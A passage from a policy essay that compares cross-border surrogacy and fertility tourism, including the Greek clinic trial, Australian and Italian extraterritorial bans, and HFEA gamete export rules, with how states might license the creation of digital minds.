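Pande concludes that banning surrogacy moves the practice elsewhere rather than ending it. Agencies certainly moved; the Israeli agency Tammuz Family, for example, worked in India, then in Nepal, and also in Georgia and Mexico.

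It is less clear whether all the clients moved with them. If India had 12,500 births a year for foreigners, the main remaining destinations replaced only a fraction of those births. Ukraine had about 1,150 and Georgia fewer than 400 in 2019. Pande's figures for the United States imply roughly 570 a year for foreigners. Thousands more births may have gone uncounted in places like Laos and Kenya, but the Indian estimate may also be far too high, or closing India's market may have prevented many births.

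The Australian data fit Pande's view better. Births abroad rose by half between 2015 and 2024, although India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia had all shut Australians out by the end of 2016.

The pandemic stopped Chinese couples from reaching surrogates in the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and Nishitani reports claims that China's black market in surrogacy grew as a result. About a thousand agencies are said to operate in China, though surrogacy is generally understood to be illegal there.

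### One arrangement in several countries

A foreign couple could once buy everything they needed for a surrogacy from one clinic in India or Thailand. After the bans, agencies began to divide the work across countries. Pande describes a route on which a Thai surrogate travels to Laos for the embryo transfer, returns to Thailand for the pregnancy, and gives birth in Singapore. The eggs may come from a clinic in Bangkok.

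Officials and doctors in each country see only part of the arrangement. Laos has no clear rule against the transfer, doctors in Thailand see a pregnant woman who wants antenatal care, and hospital staff in Singapore see a foreign patient in labour. The Thai authorities could not tell this pregnancy from any other without finding out what happened in Laos, and Pande says the arrangement may not break Thai law even if they did.

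The broker is often the only person who knows the whole plan. Brokers find the egg donor and the surrogate, book the clinics, arrange the travel and reassure the clients, and some have used surrogacy themselves. Pande argues that brokers drive the market more than demand does. They can open in a new country within months, which supports her argument, but many Australians look for a surrogate at home before they contact a foreign agency, so brokers did not create their wish for a child. A state can make brokering an offence, but a broker who works from another country is hard to prosecute.

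Splitting an arrangement across countries adds flights, paperwork and a risk of someone being stopped with every border, and a woman who falls ill may be far from the clinic that treated her. It makes sense only when no single affordable country allows the whole arrangement.

### The charges in the Greek trial

Greece has had a surrogacy law since 2002, along with court approval, a register of egg donors and a national authority for fertility clinics. On 14 October 2026 a court in Chania, Crete, opened the trial of 33 people over the activities of a private clinic there. According to enikos.gr's *Χανιά*, the charges include human trafficking, running a criminal organisation, fraud and illegal trade in eggs and sperm. iefimerida's *Stolen Eggs, Sham Treatments and a Child in Germany* reports that the court soon adjourned until December. The defendants are presumed innocent.

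Prosecutors allege that brokers recruited poor women from countries including Romania, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Georgia. Avvenire's *Tratta di donne e neonati, finte adozioni* (2026) also reports allegations that the organisers took the women's papers and kept them in guarded housing. Πρώτο Θέμα's *Μία «δότρια» ωαρίων για 63 γυναίκες και €70.000 -€120.000 για ένα παιδί* reports that there were 14 houses and that a child allegedly cost €70,000 to €120,000. Avvenire reports that the surrogates were allegedly paid €290 to €570 a month. Over nine months that is €2,610 to €5,130, or 2% to 7% of the alleged price.

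Investigators also say they traced 173 egg donors, whose eggs went to at least 1,226 women. Only 63 of the donors were on the national register when police raided the clinic in 2023. HuffPost Greece's *Σκάνδαλο κλινικής γονιμότητας στα Χανιά* describes an allegation that a 24-year-old surrogate, who was below the legal age, returned to Romania after becoming pregnant, without the required medical supervision. The clients allegedly received ultrasound pictures of another woman's pregnancy.

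According to HuffPost Greece, a 2020 decision to suspend the clinic never took effect, and investigators are asking why. If the court finds the charges proved, part of the failure will have been in Greece, where officials already had the power to close the clinic. A licensing authority for digital minds could fail in the same way even if no developer went abroad.

### Techniques that are banned at home

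Doctors and companies can also go abroad to use a technique that their own country forbids. In 2016 a boy was born after John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used mitochondrial replacement for a Jordanian couple. The mother carried a mutation in her mitochondria that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system, and two of her children had died. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have their own DNA, so Zhang's team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilised that egg.

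Since December 2015, Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an embryo carrying deliberate changes to its heritable DNA. Zhang's team therefore did the laboratory work for mitochondrial replacement in New York and transferred the embryo in Mexico. The FDA could act only on what happened within its jurisdiction, and in 2017 it told Zhang that he could not legally export such embryos and must stop marketing the technique. The UK, by contrast, had decided in 2015 to allow mitochondrial replacement under licence.

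The same American restriction stands in the way of companies that want to edit the genes of embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that reporters linked to such plans in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked for countries that would allow its work, including the United Arab Emirates.

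None of this has produced an edited baby. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin as at an early stage, testing its gene editors on cells, some from donated embryos. That research can continue in New York, and only a pregnancy would require a move. Such companies resemble AI developers more than couples do, because they plan to sell to many customers and can choose a country years before they need it.

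### A race to the bottom or a safety valve

Nishitani calls the sequence in Asia a "race to the bottom", in which each closure sends the business to a country that protects women less. The moves to Nepal and Cambodia, and the conditions she reports there, fit this description. But there is little evidence about how the women fared. Pande interviewed 31 surrogates, but only six were in Nepal and one in Cambodia, and nobody has measured surrogates' health or income before and after a market moved.

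A race to the bottom usually also means that governments loosen their rules to attract business. None of the Asian governments in this sequence is known to have done that. India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia tightened their rules once foreign clients became a scandal, and the trade moved to places that had no rules yet. If Thailand does reopen to earn money from foreigners, that would be closer to a race to the bottom.

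Not every move was to a country with weaker law. Ukraine and Georgia had clearer rules on parenthood than India did, and the United States has kept its foreign clients despite high prices. Many American states screen surrogates carefully, so people who can afford to travel there often get more protection.

The bioethicist Guido Pennings takes a more favourable view of travel, arguing in articles published in 2002 and 2004 that it acts as a safety valve. When a majority passes a law that reflects its moral beliefs, the people whom the law stops from having children will feel wronged. Letting them go abroad avoids a direct clash, because they can still have a family while the majority keeps its law. Pennings therefore preferred tolerating travel to a single European rule that one side would have to impose on the other.

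His argument works best when the destination has thought about the practice and accepts it. Mexico's Supreme Court considered surrogacy as a matter of rights and opened it to same-sex couples. The argument fits Nepal much less well, because Nepal let only foreign women act as surrogates and so had not really decided that surrogacy was acceptable. Cambodia had taken no position when the clinics arrived, and it banned them within about a year. In Nepal and Cambodia, people from richer countries avoided a dispute at home by moving it to a country that had never agreed to take it on.

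Pennings's argument also leaves out people who think the practice harms somebody. A German who opposes egg donation for religious reasons may be able to accept its being legal in Spain, but someone who believes that surrogacy exploits poor women has no reason to object less when the women are Georgian. And if the only way around the law is expensive treatment abroad, members of the minority who cannot afford it remain under the law they object to.

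### What a host for digital minds would gain

No country is known to have offered to host the creation of digital minds that other countries forbid, so this part relies on argument rather than known cases. A host could earn fees and taxes, sell electricity and attract data centres. In the previous section's invented example, the developer would still be better off going even if the host took half of its gain. The host might also get early access to systems that its neighbours lacked.

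Governments already offer tax breaks and cheap power to attract data centres. A race to the bottom therefore seems more likely for digital minds than it was for surrogacy, where governments mostly reacted to clinics that had already arrived.

Several things might deter a country from hosting digital mind creation. It would need chips, and a few countries and companies control most of the supply. Its trading partners could threaten sanctions. If the systems were dangerous as well as conscious, its own residents would be near them, although escaped software could cause harm anywhere. Residents might also object to the electricity demand, much as the sponsor of Ukraine's December bill objects to foreigners outbidding local couples.

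Scandal would probably restrain digital mind creation less than it restrained surrogacy. Thailand closed its surrogacy market after newspapers showed a baby whose parents had supposedly abandoned him, and Nepal did so after an earthquake stranded pregnant women. Newspapers could not photograph a digital mind suffering in a data centre, and experts may disagree about whether it suffers at all. An employee could leak records of how a company treated its systems, but they would cause a scandal only if the public believed that someone was being harmed.

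Closing a market for digital minds would also achieve less than closing one for surrogacy. When Thailand shut its clinics, they had to ship frozen embryos abroad and recruit new surrogates. A developer could copy its model's weights to another country in hours or days, provided it had somewhere to run them. The long public debate in Georgia gave agencies time to prepare in Albania, and a developer would need far less notice. To stop creation rather than move it abroad, a host country might have to close without warning, as Cambodia did, and then decide what to do about the minds already running.

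The safety valve looks weaker here too. It could satisfy people who dislike digital minds for reasons of tradition or taste, but not those who support a licence because badly treated minds would suffer. Such minds would suffer just as much in another country, and a single permissive host could run enough of them to serve customers worldwide.

### Data embassies

A country can sometimes apply its own law to computers in another country. Estonia stores copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement between the two governments. If an attack or invasion disabled Estonia's computers at home, its government could continue to work from there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, which is why people call the arrangement a data embassy.

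Other countries want to offer something similar to private customers. A 2018 Bahraini law allows data that foreign customers keep in Bahrain's data centres to remain under the law of the customers' own countries. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law with similar provisions.

A data embassy could remove the benefit of going abroad to avoid a creation licence. If the host country agreed that a developer's home law applied to the machines the developer rented there, the developer would still need any licence required at home. A host that hoped to profit from developers escaping their own laws would have no reason to agree. The arrangement is more useful to countries that have cheap electricity and want the investment without a reputation for lax rules.

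Conversely, if a country with strict licensing rules hosted a data embassy for a permissive one, developers could claim that creating a digital mind inside the building was legal. The local regulator might be unable to check what was running there, because the kind of immunity that protects the records in Estonia's data embassy from Luxembourg's police would also keep inspectors out. The strict country would have to state in the hosting agreement which programs may run there.

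Existing agreements do not settle this, because they mainly cover who may seize or read stored data. Starting a digital mind is a separate act from storing its file, so a rule that places the file under foreign law may not determine which country's law applies to the person who runs it.

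## Punishing or registering residents who go abroad

A government cannot close a clinic in Georgia, but it can punish its residents for using one. This requires an extraterritorial offence, which raises the expected penalty for couples considering travel. Few countries have tried this for fertility treatment, and the longest record comes from three Australian jurisdictions that have hardly enforced these laws.

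### Who is bound, and how a prosecutor proves it

Criminal law normally applies only inside a country's borders. A state can extend its law to acts abroad if it has a close enough link to the offender, usually citizenship or residence. Italy's surrogacy law applies to citizens, so an Italian who has lived in Toronto for twenty years can break it there, while a French couple living in Milan can use a surrogate in Canada without breaking it. The New South Wales law applies to people who ordinarily live in the state. A couple from Albury could escape it by moving across the Murray River to Wodonga, in Victoria, which has no equivalent offence.

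Lawmakers must also decide whether to require dual criminality, meaning that the act must also be a crime in the country where it happens. This requirement protects people from punishment for something the host country allows. A fertility ban that included it would catch almost nobody, since people choose destinations where the treatment is legal. The Australian offences can therefore apply to surrogacy that was lawful where it took place, which is one of the objections that lawyers and others raised in the ALRC's discussion paper, *Review of Surrogacy Laws* (2025).

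Dual criminality can still obstruct an investigation, because many treaties on legal cooperation let a country refuse to search premises or seize records if it does not regard the suspected act as a crime. A prosecutor in Sydney who asked for a Californian agency's accounts might not get them. Some places go further and forbid cooperation. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, several American states passed "shield laws" that stop their officials from helping other states investigate abortions that were legal where they took place.

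Most of the usable evidence is therefore at home, in bank transfers, emails and passport applications. Surrogacy leaves more evidence than egg donation, because a woman who comes home pregnant from a clinic in Alicante looks like any other pregnant woman, but two men who land in Brisbane with a newborn cannot easily hide how they became parents. Even then, a prosecutor must prove that the surrogate received more than her costs.

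### The laws in Australia, Turkey and Italy

| Jurisdiction | Who is bound | What is forbidden abroad | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | Residents | Commercial surrogacy | Up to one year in prison |
| Queensland | Residents | Commercial surrogacy | Up to three years in prison |
| New South Wales | Residents | Commercial surrogacy | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to A$110,000, or both |
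| Turkey | People who use donors abroad, and clinics that refer them | Treatment with donor eggs or sperm | One to three years in prison under a general offence |
| Italy | Citizens | All surrogacy, paid or unpaid | Three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million |

Slightly more than half of Australians live in the three jurisdictions with an explicit offence. The ALRC points out that people elsewhere could still be prosecuted under "long arm" laws, such as a section of Western Australia's criminal code, if part of the offence took place in Australia. Signing a contract in Perth with a Ukrainian agency might be enough.

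In March 2010, Turkey's health ministry extended the country's ban on donor eggs and sperm to treatment abroad. Zeynep Gürtin's *Banning Reproductive Travel* (2011) describes Turkey as the first country to legislate against such journeys. The ministry relied on an existing offence of changing or concealing a child's descent. To prove that offence, a prosecutor would normally need a DNA test and a reason to ask for one. The ban is easier to enforce against Turkish clinics that refer patients abroad, because inspectors can find the referral letters.

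Italy's Law 40 of 2004 made surrogacy a crime within the country. Prosecutors struggled to apply it to couples returning from abroad, partly because Italian courts disagreed about dual criminality, and in 2016 the country's highest court upheld the acquittal of a couple who had used a surrogate in Ukraine. Law 169 of 2024 removed the doubt by extending the offence to citizens who commit it abroad. The law applies abroad only to Italians, so its supporters' description of surrogacy as a "universal crime" is misleading, because any state may punish a universal crime such as piracy, whoever commits it. Italians also remain free to travel for donor eggs.

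The Italian law took effect in December 2024 and cannot apply to earlier acts. A pregnancy lasts nine months and a criminal case often takes years, so there has been little time for a record like Australia's to build up.

### Fifteen years of referrals and no trial

Australian judges sometimes learn of an overseas surrogacy when the parents apply for orders about the child. The ALRC cites four cases, decided between 2011 and 2025, in which a family court referred the parents to prosecutors. It says such referrals are rare and that none has led to a prosecution. In earlier years, Queensland prosecuted a few people for surrogacy under a 1988 Act that banned all surrogacy, including unpaid arrangements at home.

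Prosecutors are understandably reluctant to bring charges. By the time a case reaches them, the child has been born, and jailing the parents would punish the child too. Charging the surrogate also makes little sense, since the ban exists partly to protect her. The UK, New Zealand and Canada have been just as reluctant to prosecute breaches of their domestic bans.

An unenforced offence can still do harm. Some parents avoid applying for legal parenthood because the application would require them to admit to a crime, and the child then grows up with people who are not its legal parents. The ALRC thinks it highly likely that many families never apply.

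The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of punishment keeps people at home. A 2019 review for the government of Western Australia found that the offences deter some people, while others ignore or evade them. A 2014 survey of Australians using surrogacy, by Sam Everingham and colleagues, also found people willing to go despite a ban, like the interviewees in Jackson and colleagues' study who treated the law as a technicality. A South Australian review quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2019) left the question of effectiveness open.

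Surveys of this sort mostly reach people who are still pursuing surrogacy. Someone who gave up after reading about a two-year prison sentence is unlikely to belong to a surrogacy forum. The lack of prosecutions also proves little by itself, as the Western Australian review recognised, because people who were deterred would not have been prosecuted. A better test would compare overseas births per head in Sydney and Brisbane with those in Melbourne and Adelaide, before and after the offences began. Overseas surrogacy births to Australians have risen since 2015, so the bans did not stop the growth, but it might have been faster without them.

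### A million euros, one chance in a thousand

If an Italian couple faced a fine of €1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay it, the expected cost would be €1,000. That is about one per cent of what many couples pay for surrogacy in the United States, and less than the price of their flights. If 250 couples went every year, one couple would be punished every four years on average.

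A couple may fear the law more than an expected cost of €1,000 suggests. The fine would ruin most families, Italian law adds prison, and many people will pay far more than €1,000 to avoid a small risk of disaster. Others will assume they won't be punished. Still, the arithmetic shows that raising the fine is a poor substitute for raising the chance of paying it. A civil penalty of €20,000 that one couple in ten had to pay would double the expected cost to €2,000 and bankrupt far fewer people.

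### Cohen's argument for following people abroad

In *Circumvention Tourism* (2012), the American legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen defends extraterritorial punishment in some cases. He begins with acts that a state is justified in banning because they seriously harm someone. For example, it is illegal for parents in London to have their daughter's genitals cut. If they fly her to a country where the procedure is legal, she suffers the same injury, and both she and her parents still belong to the home state. Few people think that the journey should protect the parents from punishment, and the UK and many other countries punish parents who do this.

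Cohen argues that states should be consistent about punishing citizens for what they do at home and abroad. If a country bans abortion because it regards the fetus as a person, that view gives it the same kind of reason to punish citizens who have abortions abroad. His argument is conditional, so a reader who thinks the ban is unjustified at home can accept the argument and still oppose punishing anyone.

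The case of the girl taken abroad is a poor analogy for surrogacy, because she existed before the journey and was worse off after it. A child born to a surrogate in Tbilisi would not exist if the parents had stayed at home, so it is hard to say that going there harmed the child. In *Regulating Reproduction* (2011), Cohen himself argued that laws restricting reproduction in the name of the resulting child's interests overlook this problem. The surrogate may well be harmed, but she is Georgian, and Australia or Italy would be protecting her from a choice that her own government allows.

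The argument is stronger if a broker has deceived or coerced the woman. Even then, a separate surrogacy offence may add little, because Australian federal law already covers trafficking, forced pregnancy and practices similar to slavery. The ALRC notes that these offences could apply to exploitative surrogacy overseas. They also focus on the organisers, whom several people the ALRC consulted considered the right target.

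### Van Hoof and Pennings's reply

Wannes Van Hoof and Guido Pennings, in *Extraterritoriality for Cross-Border Reproductive Care* (2011), think states should punish residents for what they do abroad only when it is a grave wrong condemned across the world. They see democracies' disagreement about donor eggs and surrogacy, even after open debate, as a reason for a majority to tolerate people who travel for treatment. Pennings's earlier idea of travel as a safety valve supports the same conclusion, since punishing travellers would close off that outlet.

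The requirement of worldwide condemnation looks too strict. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, twenty years before most other rich countries signed a treaty to do the same. German firms could still deduct foreign bribes from their taxes in the 1990s. It would be odd to say the United States should have waited. But unlike surrogacy, bribery was already illegal in most of the countries where the companies paid the bribes, so American law helped to enforce the host country's own rules.

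Van Hoof and Pennings have more historical support on enforcement. In 1991 the German press reported that border police had made a woman returning from the Netherlands undergo a gynaecological examination to look for signs of an abortion. A year later, Irish voters decided that their constitution's protection of the unborn should not limit anyone's freedom to travel. Many of those voters presumably believed that abortion killed a person, so on Cohen's reasoning they were inconsistent. But they may have thought that stopping women at the ports would require the state to do intolerable things.

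Cohen has the stronger argument on principle, because a serious wrong does not become acceptable when committed abroad, but this does not show that surrogacy bans should apply abroad. People disagree about whether a well-run surrogacy arrangement wrongs anyone, and the home state is usually in the worst position to find out, since the surrogate, the clinic and the contract are all in another country.

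### Registration instead of a ban

The ALRC had been working on a different approach since 2025, and its final report reached the federal parliament on 17 November 2026. Its 47 recommendations include requiring intended parents to register before they enter an overseas arrangement (Carolino, 2026, *Law Reform Commission suggests national approach to overseas surrogacy*). They would receive official guidance and have to get legal advice in both Australia and the destination country.

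Parents would also have to take reasonable steps to avoid risky arrangements, which HeadTopics describes as those that are unlawful in the destination, fall short of minimum Australian requirements or pose a significant risk. Parents who failed to do so could face a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction.

The ALRC's discussion paper had proposed something closer to a list of approved countries. Parents going to a listed country could register at once, while anyone going elsewhere would have to show that the arrangement was not exploitative. The ALRC admitted that such a list would be hard to maintain because conditions abroad change quickly. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids part of this problem by making parents check conditions themselves, but it leaves them less sure in advance whether they have done enough.

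The discussion paper also proposed letting registered parents start the citizenship and passport applications before the birth. Otherwise, a passport for a baby born to an overseas surrogate can take five or six months. Parents who did not register would risk a penalty, but could still apply for the child's citizenship and for legal parenthood. It seems right to penalize the parents rather than the child, who had no say.

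Carolino reports that civil penalties would replace "ineffective criminal prohibitions". Press coverage is less clear on whether this would apply to arrangements abroad. The discussion paper proposed repealing the extraterritorial offences in all three jurisdictions, but EconoTimes' *Australia’s Law Reform Commission Urges National Surrogacy Rules* (2026) mentions the replacement only for prohibited arrangements inside Australia.

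The ALRC argued that a dedicated regulator would be more willing to seek a fine than prosecutors have been to seek a conviction, and that parents who do not fear prison are more likely to ask for advice. Both claims are plausible, but neither has been tested on overseas surrogacy. A fine still takes money from the baby's household, so a regulator might hesitate for the same reason prosecutors did. Evidence from a clinic in Bogotá would be just as hard to get, although a civil case needs less proof.

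Unlike a criminal ban, a register that people joined before the pregnancy would have the benefit of counting even the couples who come home without a baby.

Whether Australia owes anything to women overseas is also disputed. The ALRC holds that Australia has a responsibility to prevent its people from taking part in exploitative surrogacy abroad. The federal Attorney-General's Department (2025) told the inquiry that Australia's human rights obligations generally apply only within the country, and that the destination country's obligations usually govern what happens there. These positions are compatible if the responsibility is moral rather than legal, but then the case for registration depends on politicians accepting that responsibility.

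### What the opponents want

Opponents of surrogacy think the commission started from the wrong question. In its *ACL Submission to the ALRC Surrogacy Law Review Discussion Paper* (2026), the Australian Christian Lobby accuses the commission of assuming that demand for surrogacy must be met. The lobby supports extraterritorial bans. Klein, in *Do Australians really want more surrogate pregnancies?*, written before the final report, objects that nobody has a right to a child. The Attorney-General's Department agrees with her on that point of law. Klein also cites critics who say surrogacy violates the rights of both mother and child.

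CBC Network, an American group that campaigns against surrogacy, replied to the discussion paper in its *Submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission* (2025). It argues that a national regulator would make surrogacy permanent, whereas leaving the matter to the states would at least allow one of them to restrict it. After the final report came out, Cervini (2026), in *As other nations ban surrogacy, Australia moves the other way*, called the proposed payments for non-economic losses a stepping stone towards a commercial system.

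These critics can fairly reply to the commission that if nobody has enforced the criminal law, its failure to deter people might be a reason to enforce it. The legal academic Patrick Parkinson told the inquiry that keeping a ban without enforcing it undermines the rule of law, a complaint that can support either repeal or prosecution. But prosecutors in three jurisdictions have had well over a decade to bring a case, under governments of different parties, and the critics have yet to explain what would change prosecutors' minds.

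The federal government has no plans to legislate "at this time", according to an ABC report cited by EconoTimes. Any uniform scheme would need the states' cooperation or a new federal law.

### Companies that create digital minds abroad

No country is known to have made it a crime for its residents to create a digital mind abroad. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether such an offence would work, only argument and some experience with other corporate crimes.

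Companies are easier to pursue than parents. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, whereas any couple can look for a surrogate. A large developer has offices, bank accounts and customers at home, so a court can collect a fine. It also leaves records that an unhappy employee can hand to a regulator, including cloud bills, engineers' messages and logs of when each copy started. Prosecutors would not have to consider a baby's welfare and would probably have little sympathy for the defendant.

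The chance of punishment matters even more for companies because they stand to gain so much. In the earlier invented example, a developer that ran 100,000 copies abroad would gain $89.3 million before any penalty. If the chance of punishment were one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $89 billion to remove that gain. If the chance were one in two, a fine of $178.6 million, or a little under $1,800 per copy, would be enough. Setting the fine per copy has the advantage that the total grows with the offence.

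The prosecutor would also have to prove what the company had made, and the company could call expert witnesses to testify that its system felt nothing. A stand-in such as the system's size would be far easier to prove from the company's records.

A company could avoid a law that binds only resident companies by using a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal person resident in the host country. A creation licence could address this by making parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries, as anti-bribery law can. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company that does business in Britain is liable if someone acting for it, which can include a subsidiary, pays a bribe anywhere in the world to win it business. The company has a defence if it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The ALRC's duty to take reasonable steps resembles this defence, and it would suit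 companies better than couples because companies employ people to check compliance.

Moving the whole company abroad is harder to counter. Leaving is expensive for a firm with thousands of staff, but a start-up with ten employees could settle in a permissive country before it had any assets at home that could be seized. A law that bound citizens abroad would still apply to founders who kept their nationality, but their home country could enforce it only if they came back or the host country extradited them. The host might refuse, or pass a shield law of its own.

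The home state could then use access to its market to enforce its rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to developers anywhere in the world if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use what the systems produce. Australia plans similar rules for safety. Piper Alderman reports that the rules, which the government announced on 10 November 2026, would cover the most advanced AI companies "operating in Australia", a condition that does not depend on where they are based. A developer that wanted Australian customers would have to comply, but one that ran digital minds for its own research, or sold their work only in other countries, would have no reason to.

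Punishing a company could also harm the minds it created. Australian prosecutors hesitate to charge parents because a child needs them, and a digital mind may likewise need its developer to pay for electricity. A fine that bankrupted the company could lead someone to switch off the machines. A court would have to decide who should run the machines before imposing the fine, much as it arranges care for a child before sending a parent to prison.

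### Small creators, and minds without a nationality

Individuals who create digital minds would be more like intended parents. If a suitable model's weights could be downloaded, a student could rent a server in another country and start a copy without leaving home. The only domestic trace might be a small monthly charge on a credit card. A million-euro fine would do little to deter someone who could never pay it, and there might be thousands of such people. Some would be as devoted to what they had made as any parent, which would also make them awkward to prosecute.

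Cohen's argument applies unevenly to digital minds. A mind created abroad has no earlier life to compare with its present one and belongs to no home state, so creating it is more like surrogacy than like taking a daughter abroad for genital cutting. The daughter's case is a much closer comparison if a developer first runs a digital mind at home and then sends it abroad for experiments that home law forbids, because the mind already exists and the move makes it worse off. A state might reasonably begin with an offence that covers only this second case. Van Hoof and Pennings's test would count against criminalising either for now, since there is no international agreement on whether any AI system can be wronged.

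Registration could suit an authority that wanted to protect digital minds. A developer would notify the authority before creating a digital mind abroad, get advice on the law in both countries and show that the host country had some rules on welfare. Like easier licences, registration would not help an authority that wanted to prevent digital minds altogether.

Developers would have to trust that the register would not be used to incriminate them. Australian parents avoid the family court when applying means confessing to a crime, and companies have lawyers to warn them of the same risk. The Australian parliamentary committee on AI has considered this problem for safety incidents. According to Piper Alderman, it wants wider limits on the use of information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, so that regulators could not impose penalties based on the report itself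 but could still investigate independently. A similar rule would let a developer admit that it had started a digital mind in another country without giving prosecutors the evidence they need, and the authority would at least learn that the mind existed.

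## Controls on suppliers: clinics, gametes, chips and cloud providers

Prosecutors have rarely managed to punish people who travel, but a state can also regulate the businesses that supply them, such as fertility clinics. Some people want to govern AI the same way, through the companies that sell or rent out chips.

### Gametes that cross the UK border

A British woman can fly to Prague for fertility treatment without anyone's permission. But if she wants to use eggs she has frozen in London, she needs her clinic's help, because only a licence holder may store them, and the clinic needs the HFEA's authority to send them abroad.

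HFEA's *Import and export of gametes and embryos (Great Britain)* (2021) sets out the standing conditions for clinics in Great Britain. The foreign clinic must have official authorisation in its own country, a certified quality system, and records that trace every sample from donor to patient and back. Whoever provided the gametes must have agreed in writing to their export to that country, after being told that its law on parenthood may differ. Nobody may have paid more for them than the HFEA allows. The British clinic must also refuse to export gametes or embryos for a use that would be unlawful in a British clinic, so patients cannot get round a British ban by shipping their embryos abroad.

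Similar conditions apply to imports. The donor must be identifiable, and the gametes must meet British screening standards. A clinic that imports regularly needs a written agreement with its foreign supplier that lets the HFEA inspect the supplier's premises during the agreement and for two years afterwards. The contract thus gives the HFEA a power abroad that no British statute could. Clinics may not import eggs or embryos made abroad by mitochondrial replacement, although the UK licenses the technique at home.

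A clinic that cannot meet the conditions may apply for permission in a particular case, and the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides the application (HFEA, *What are Special Directions?*).

### The Diane Blood case

Diane and Stephen Blood married in 1991 and began trying for a child in late 1994. Stephen contracted meningitis on 26 February 1995. While he was in a coma, doctors took two sperm samples at Diane's request, the second shortly before they declared him dead. The Infertility Research Trust, a licence holder, froze both samples.

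The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires a man's written consent before anyone stores his sperm, and Stephen Blood had not given it. His widow therefore asked to take the sperm to Belgium, where clinics did not require written consent. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) refused, and in October 1996 the High Court dismissed her challenge. The HFEA reconsidered her request on 21 November and refused again.

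The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, ex parte DB* (1997) records the HFEA's four reasons for refusing to let Diane Blood export her late husband's sperm. Parliament had required written consent, given after an opportunity for counselling. The HFEA thought it would be wrong to let her avoid that requirement by exporting the sperm, and she had no connection with any country she was considering. It was also reluctant to infer a man's wishes from someone else's evidence, and her husband had never considered export.

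On 6 February 1997 the court agreed that treating her in the UK would be illegal. The law did not require written consent when a couple received treatment together, but that exception could not apply once the man had died. The trust should not have frozen the sperm either, but nobody proposed to prosecute it because it had acted in good faith and consulted the HFEA.

The HFEA lost on the question of export. European law gave citizens a right to receive services, including medical treatment, in other member states. The HFEA's barrister argued that Diane Blood could have any treatment she liked in Belgium but could not take the sperm with her. The court replied that without the sperm she could not have the only treatment she wanted. Refusing export therefore interfered with her right, and the HFEA had to show that the refusal did not discriminate, served an important public interest, suited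 its purpose and went no further than necessary.

A state may restrict this right to stop people from evading its laws, and the court accepted that the HFEA could refuse an export for that reason in a suitable case. But the HFEA's members had received almost no advice on European law. Their fear of setting a precedent also no longer applied, because the court had declared the storage unlawful and no clinic could lawfully freeze sperm in those circumstances again. The court told the HFEA to reconsider but did not order it to allow the export.

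McCarthy (1997) told clinics in *Chief Executive's letter* that the HFEA would reconsider the export on 27 February. The HFEA then allowed it, but stressed that the case was exceptional, in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Widow may use sperm of husband in Belgium*. A Brussels clinic treated Diane Blood, and her first son was born in 1998, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Life after death*. The later judgment *L v The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* mentions a second child.

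The HFEA was able to delay this treatment for almost two years because a British licence holder had the sperm. It has no such power over a patient who uses a foreign donor. A European right eventually overrode its control, but British patients can no longer use that right because the UK has left the EU.

In a later dispute over export to the United States, a couple could not rely on European law. Their daughter, who had cancer, died in 2011, and they wanted to send her three frozen eggs there so that the mother could carry a grandchild. The daughter had signed a form to keep the eggs in storage after her death, but the clinic never gave her the form about their use by others. The HFEA refused permission in 2014. In *Mr & Mrs M v HFEA* (2016), the Court of Appeal set the refusal aside because the HFEA's committee had misstated some of the evidence and had not explained why the daughter needed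 the information it said she lacked. The court also held that the HFEA may waive formalities such as a signature when it approves an export, but may not use that power to let people circumvent the Act.

An EU country that licensed digital minds might face Diane Blood's argument. A developer refused a licence could claim a right to buy cloud services in another member state, and the licensing authority would have to justify obstructing the purchase. The court's reasoning suggests that the authority could do so, since states may prevent evasion and have some latitude on moral questions. The authority would have to weigh the developer's rights before refusing, which the HFEA had failed to do in Blood's case.

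### One donor, at least 197 children

British export rules apply to each shipment separately. Regulators also need to limit the total number of children per sperm donor, because with each additional child, the donor's other children gain a half-sibling and a hidden disease can spread further. Most countries that have such a limit set it nationally.

EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by European public broadcasters, traced the sperm of a Danish man who began donating to the European Sperm Bank in Copenhagen in 2005. The bank supplied his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries until 2023, and women had at least 197 children with it. By June 2026 the count had reached 210, according to *La historia de Julie, sobreviviente de cáncer tras heredar la mutación genética* (Requena, 2026). Up to a fifth of his sperm cells carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that protects the body against tumours.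 Children who inherit the mutation have a very high risk of cancer, and some have died. The donor had passed all the medical checks, and the bank says preventive screening could not have found the mutation.

Three countries account for 187 of the 197 children:

| Country | Limit per donor | Children from this donor |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 25 families (a recommendation) | 99, of whom 49 were in at least 33 Danish families |
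| Belgium | 6 families | 53, with 38 mothers |
| Spain | 6 children | 35, of whom 25 had mothers who had travelled to Spain |

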